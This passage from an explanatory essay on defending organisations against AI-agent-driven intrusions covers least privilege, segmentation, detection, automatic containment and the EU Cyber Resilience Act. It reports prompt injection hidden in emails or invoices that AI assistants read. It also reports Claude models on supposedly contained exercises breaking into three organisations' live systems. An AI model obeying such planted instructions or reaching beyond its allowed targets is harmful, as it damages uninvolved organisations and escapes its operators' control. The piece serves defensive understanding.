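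If the company leaves all 40 systems as they are but arranges its network so that a typical break-in does half as much harm, its expected loss falls by half. Halving the risk of every system would reduce the loss by only about a quarter. This comparison matters more when an agent can try one way in after another, because the company's safety then depends on its worst system rather than its average one. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any organisation with many exposed systems and a small chance of a flaw in each.

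Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access it needs. The CISA alert applies this to internet-facing equipment, which should be able to reach only the internal resources its job requires. Agents have made excess permissions more dangerous. In the November alert, the FBI describes attackers using ARTEX to check automatically what stolen cloud credentials allowed them to do, with each check taking less than a second. An agent would discover almost at once that an old account could read the payroll, even if the administrator had forgotten this for years.

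The FBI applies the same principle to companies' own AI tools. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or invoice that an AI assistant will read, and the assistant may carry them out. So the bureau wants any tool that reads outside material to be unable to make payments or change records without a person's approval. The assistant's weakness is a form of misplaced trust that no update reliably removes.

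Separating a network puts barriers between its parts, so an intruder who takes over the web server cannot simply connect to the machines that hold the accounts. The Cathedral case is weak evidence that this works. The agents reached sales and personnel systems but not the model weights. However, Cathedral says it deliberately kept its access to a minimum, so it may not have tried to reach the weights.

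The FBI's November alert describes a more direct example, in which attackers using ARTEX tried several techniques for moving on to domain controllers, the servers that manage a Windows network's accounts. Endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that watches for suspicious actions and stops them, blocked the attempts. The agent had already got in and was using standard methods, and this ordinary security product worked without any information about the flaw the agent had come through.

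The alert doesn't give the number of attempts or of organisations involved. In the same table, the FBI lists attackers checking which Windows machines lacked one particular protection product, and elsewhere stealing the key that a domain controller uses to authenticate every account. So agents look for machines without the software, which works where it is installed.

### Detection and the decision to disconnect

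Intrusions by AI agents are noticeable because the agents send bursts of requests, make many failed attempts, and sometimes leave the name "artex" in the traffic. CISA advises watching for such bursts, security tools that suddenly stop running, and unusual outgoing connections. It also advises keeping the logs on a separate system where an intruder cannot alter them.

Noisy activity helps defenders only if someone is monitoring for it. Anthropic noticed some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, but Anthropic is an unusually well-equipped victim. The University of Lugano seems to have taken about a week to notice. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) describes more worrying cases, in which Claude models on supposedly contained exercises got into the live systems of three organisations. Two of the three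 had not noticed. Anthropic found the intrusions, some of which dated from April, only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Three organisations are a tiny sample, but like most victims, they had no reason to expect an attack.

Defenders also have to act on an alert in time. "An alert can arrive in seconds," Roth writes, but the decision to shut down a working system can take an hour. That delay would leave two hours to stop a three-hour intrusion, but Zorz notes that some intrusions now go from a first foothold to data theft within minutes.

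CISA's remedy is to give staff advance permission to act. The FBI's December notice goes further and recommends that the main containment steps, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, run automatically and that staff review them afterwards.

Automatic containment can cause the interruption it is supposed to prevent. Monitoring software reacts to unusual behaviour, which is often innocent, as when an accountant downloads a year's invoices for the auditors. Suppose one alarm in 50 is a real attack. Cutting off the machine every time is worthwhile only if a prevented break-in would have done more than 49 times as much harm as a needless interruption. That is easily true for a receptionist's laptop that goes offline for 20 minutes, but it may not be for the computer that controls a town's water pumps. Someone who learns which behaviour triggers the shutdown can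 also cause an outage on purpose without breaking in.

Shutting down a service can be disruptive even when people make the decision deliberately. When ConnectWise suspended its backup service in October, thousands of service providers had to do without it for 11 days. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos imagines the person at a small water utility who receives an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without stopping the water. Thomas wants the federal government to pay for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share. Until such monitoring exists, these operators could automate the steps that are easy to undo, such as forcing a suspicious user to log in again, and decide the harder ones in advance.

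### Defenders with the same tools

A penetration test is the only measure on the list that can find an undiscovered error in an organisation's own software before an attacker does. The FBI doubts that occasional tests are enough, because they measure only resistance to attacks at human speed. It recommends automated testing, which can also find attack routes that combine several minor mistakes. It also says organisations should first fix problems that lie on a path to critical systems, instead of fixing them in order of severity.

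Cathedral's test shows the value of testing with agents, whatever one thinks of how it was conducted. The agents found a real way in, and Anthropic closed it before any attacker was known to have used it. The July incidents show that an agent told to attack a practice target can end up in somebody else's network, so an organisation that runs such tests needs firm technical limits on what the agent can reach. A dental practice should probably leave such testing to a specialist.

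AI has helped defenders most where the same people could find and fix the flaws. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had used a preview of Claude Mythos to identify and patch 271 flaws in the browser. Mozilla owns the code, employs people who understand it and can send the fix to every user.

Repairs lag when an outsider finds the flaws, as they have in Anthropic's ledger of open-source findings. Matthews (2026) reports a smaller example in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*. The security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. The five flaws that the firm has identified publicly have fixes, but many of those it reported privately still have none. Publicity may have sped up those five fixes, but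 it is at least as likely that the firm followed the usual practice of publishing flaws once fixes are ready.

Those flaws also show that adding AI agents for protection carries a risk, since attackers can get into a company's systems through the software that connects the agents to them.

The UK NCSC argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One reason is surely that defenders suffer more from their agents' mistakes. If an attacking agent crashes a server or misreads a reply, its operator loses a few minutes, whereas a defending agent that makes the same mistake causes an outage. According to Futurescot, the NCSC nevertheless hopes that "red" agents will one day look for weaknesses while "blue" ones detect and contain intruders at machine speed. Forrester reports that AI already offers a more modest benefit by shortening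 the time analysts spend investigating alerts, particularly about phishing.

### Victims, makers and the burden of repair

Victims do not always create the vulnerabilities that agents use. Anthropic did not write the flawed business software, and PHP's users did not write PHP. Schütz's sentence can still sound like a reproach to victims, because it implies that they left a vulnerability open, and the advice that follows is all about what they should do. A software maker can fix an error once for everybody, while thousands of customers each have to fix it at their own expense. The Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) concluded that software makers should be liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions.

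Officials still put much of their emphasis on users. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the UK NCSC as writing that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and summarises its message as a warning that those who neglect the basics have less and less margin for error. In *Cyber chief*, the agency blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

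Users share some of the responsibility. The FortiGate owners chose their own passwords and opened their management pages to the internet, and better code would not have protected them. Users also decide which products to buy, and a company that always buys the cheapest gives makers little reason to spend money on security.

But makers influence even these choices. They could design a firewall to reject common passwords, require a second login step from the start, and keep its management page closed to the internet until the owner opens it. Most people never change a product's default settings, so I think makers share responsibility for passwords and exposure, and they are almost entirely responsible for errors in the code.

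### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers partly responsible for this protection. It covers most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, wherever the manufacturer is based, so Swiss companies that sell them in the EU have to comply.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The maker must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the risk, which is the most useful duty for a customer with no update to install. The reporting duties also cover products that were on the market before the Act.

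The larger duties begin on 11 December 2027, when makers must start selling products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings. They must also test the products regularly, repair flaws without delay and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Products already on the market by that date are exempt from these requirements unless the maker substantially changes them. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

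The Act requires products to have no *known* flaws, which is sensible because no maker could promise a product with no flaws at all. But it also gives makers a reason to search less, just as AI makes searching easier, because they must repair any flaws they find before they can sell the product. The duty to test should counteract this, but much will depend on how thorough a test the authorities expect.

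The Act would have made little difference in the Cathedral case. Its reporting duty covers malicious exploitation, not good-faith research, and the Act doesn't cover many business tools that run entirely on the supplier's servers. It doesn't cover ordinary websites either, so the contractor who forgot a check in the dental practice's appointment page would owe the practice nothing under the Act. The vendor of the practice's remote-access product would have duties, but the Act's preamble makes an exception to automatic updates for products meant for professional networks, so the dentist may still have to turn those updates on.
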